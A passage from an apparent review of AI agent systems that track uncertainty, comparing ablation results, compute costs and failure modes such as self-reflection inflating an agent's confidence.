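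The six-sample vote also uses extra computation, but AUQ solved about seven more of the 140 chores, so its gain probably isn't due to sampling alone. However, the methods' compute budgets weren't exactly equal, and seven chores is a small difference.

### Did tracking uncertainty produce the gains?

All five systems use more computation than a simple agent, and the extra computation alone might improve their results. Abaskohi and colleagues tested this most clearly by adding the parts of DeepRewind in different combinations. The table shows GPT-4o's results on DRBench, a set of business research tasks.

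| Version | Premature commitments | Expected findings included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Graph only | 31.5% | 16.3% |
| Graph and predictions, with no effect on decisions | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| Rollback without blocking | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Blocking without rollback | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Full system | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Keeping the record, and even predicting which commitments were risky, made almost no difference until the software could act on the predictions, so the extra model calls don't explain the gain. The results for findings are better evidence of this than those for premature commitments, because DeepRewind calculates support for a claim in the same way as the measure of premature commitment. Even the full system missed about four in five of the expected findings.

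EvoBelief's results support the same conclusion. In the grid game, the researchers let the agent run the same experiments and learn rules but stopped it from carrying out plans based on them. Its success rate fell, especially when the solution required several steps in the right order.

Singh and colleagues tested whether an agent needs fine degrees of confidence by training Agent-BRACE with only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", instead of seven. Average success fell from 72.8% to 68.3% with Qwen2.5-3B and from 79.3% to 65.3% with Qwen3-4B. Both versions used two models at each step, so the number of labels is the most likely reason for the difference. Individual results warrant caution, though, because removing the two rewards for accurate and up-to-date claims raised success in the cooking games from 69% to 82% but lowered it in the other two types of game.

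Replacing the labelled claims with an ordinary summary lowered success much more, by 33 to 34 percentage points, but the change also replaced a trained model with an untrained summariser. When the researchers kept the labelled claims but, during reinforcement learning, stopped training the model that wrote them, success was 11 to 12 points higher than with the summary. Even that gap may partly reflect the model's earlier training in writing such claims.

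The evidence from PoS is weaker on this question. Its main ablations removed the Sentinel's checks or the recovery from trapping, but not the confidence values. On software failures, PoS also used five times as many tokens as an agent that read its full history. Luo and colleagues gave the methods the same limit on actions but not on tokens, so some of the gain could come from additional computation. Additional computation probably isn't the only cause, because removing recovery reduced token use by only 9% but lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 34.0%.

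### What the systems cost and who judges the evidence

The systems differ widely in cost and in how far they rely on a model's judgement.

| System | Cost | How it judges evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRewind | 6.5% more input tokens, 4.2% more output tokens, 14% more time | A model predicts effects; code applies thresholds |
| EvoBelief | Two model calls per decision on chores, about 8.5 in the grid game | Code compares predictions with recorded outcomes |
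| Agent-BRACE | Two models at each step, plus training | A trained model assigns the labels |
| PoS | Five times the tokens on software failures | The agent revises its beliefs after checks by the same model |
| AUQ | Extra samples whenever confidence is low | The agent rates its own actions |

Finishing a task in fewer steps can offset the extra work at each step. On chores that both agents completed, AUQ took 13.7 steps on average, compared with 16.2 for the ordinary agent. But stricter thresholds quickly add model calls. In a separate test, raising AUQ's threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increased success from 87.9% to 92.1% and roughly doubled the number of calls. Raising it again to 0.95 required still more calls, and success fell to 90.0%.

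EvoBelief relies least on the model's assessment of its own work. It counts a surprise as evidence only if the surprise appears in the environment's output, not just in the agent's summary. This rule is easier to apply in a game, where code can check whether a door opened, than in research, where someone has to interpret what a document says.

### When a tidy record gives a bad guess authority

Writing a guess into a structured record can make it look better supported than it is. In AUQ's threshold tests, reflection raised the agent's confidence at least 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, partly because the failed runs had started with lower confidence. In some failed runs, the model invented a plausible solution to its own doubts, which they call "delusional confirmation". The memory then stores the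 higher confidence score for later steps, but not the fact that the model reached it by persuading itself.

Reflection also led the agent away from some correct conclusions. In one task, it had found the right pen, but its reflection raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, and it went to look elsewhere and ran out of steps. Overall, AUQ completed 20 chores that the ordinary agent failed, but it failed five that the ordinary agent completed.

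DeepRewind can overstate the evidence because it adds up the weight of each source and removes only repeated web addresses. If five websites copied the same error, it could count them as five sources. Abaskohi and colleagues did not measure how accurate DeepRewind's predictions about commitments were. They warn that a wrong prediction could create "false confidence" that a claim is safe or easy to undo.

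PoS has a similar weakness in diagnostic tasks, where it counts a large enough change in confidence as progress. If the sales-report agent's confidence in the time-zone explanation fell from 70% to 30%, and its confidence in the test-data explanation rose from 30% to 70%, PoS would record progress even if the agent had seen no new evidence.

Missing links between conclusions can do as much harm as bad scores. If the agent never recorded that its conclusion about the payroll export depended on the time-zone diagnosis, it would keep that conclusion even after the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, and the record would still look complete.

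Code can reliably record that the test failed again after the time-zone change. Deciding whether that result disproves the diagnosis is harder, because the test would also fail if the agent had changed the time zone in the wrong file.
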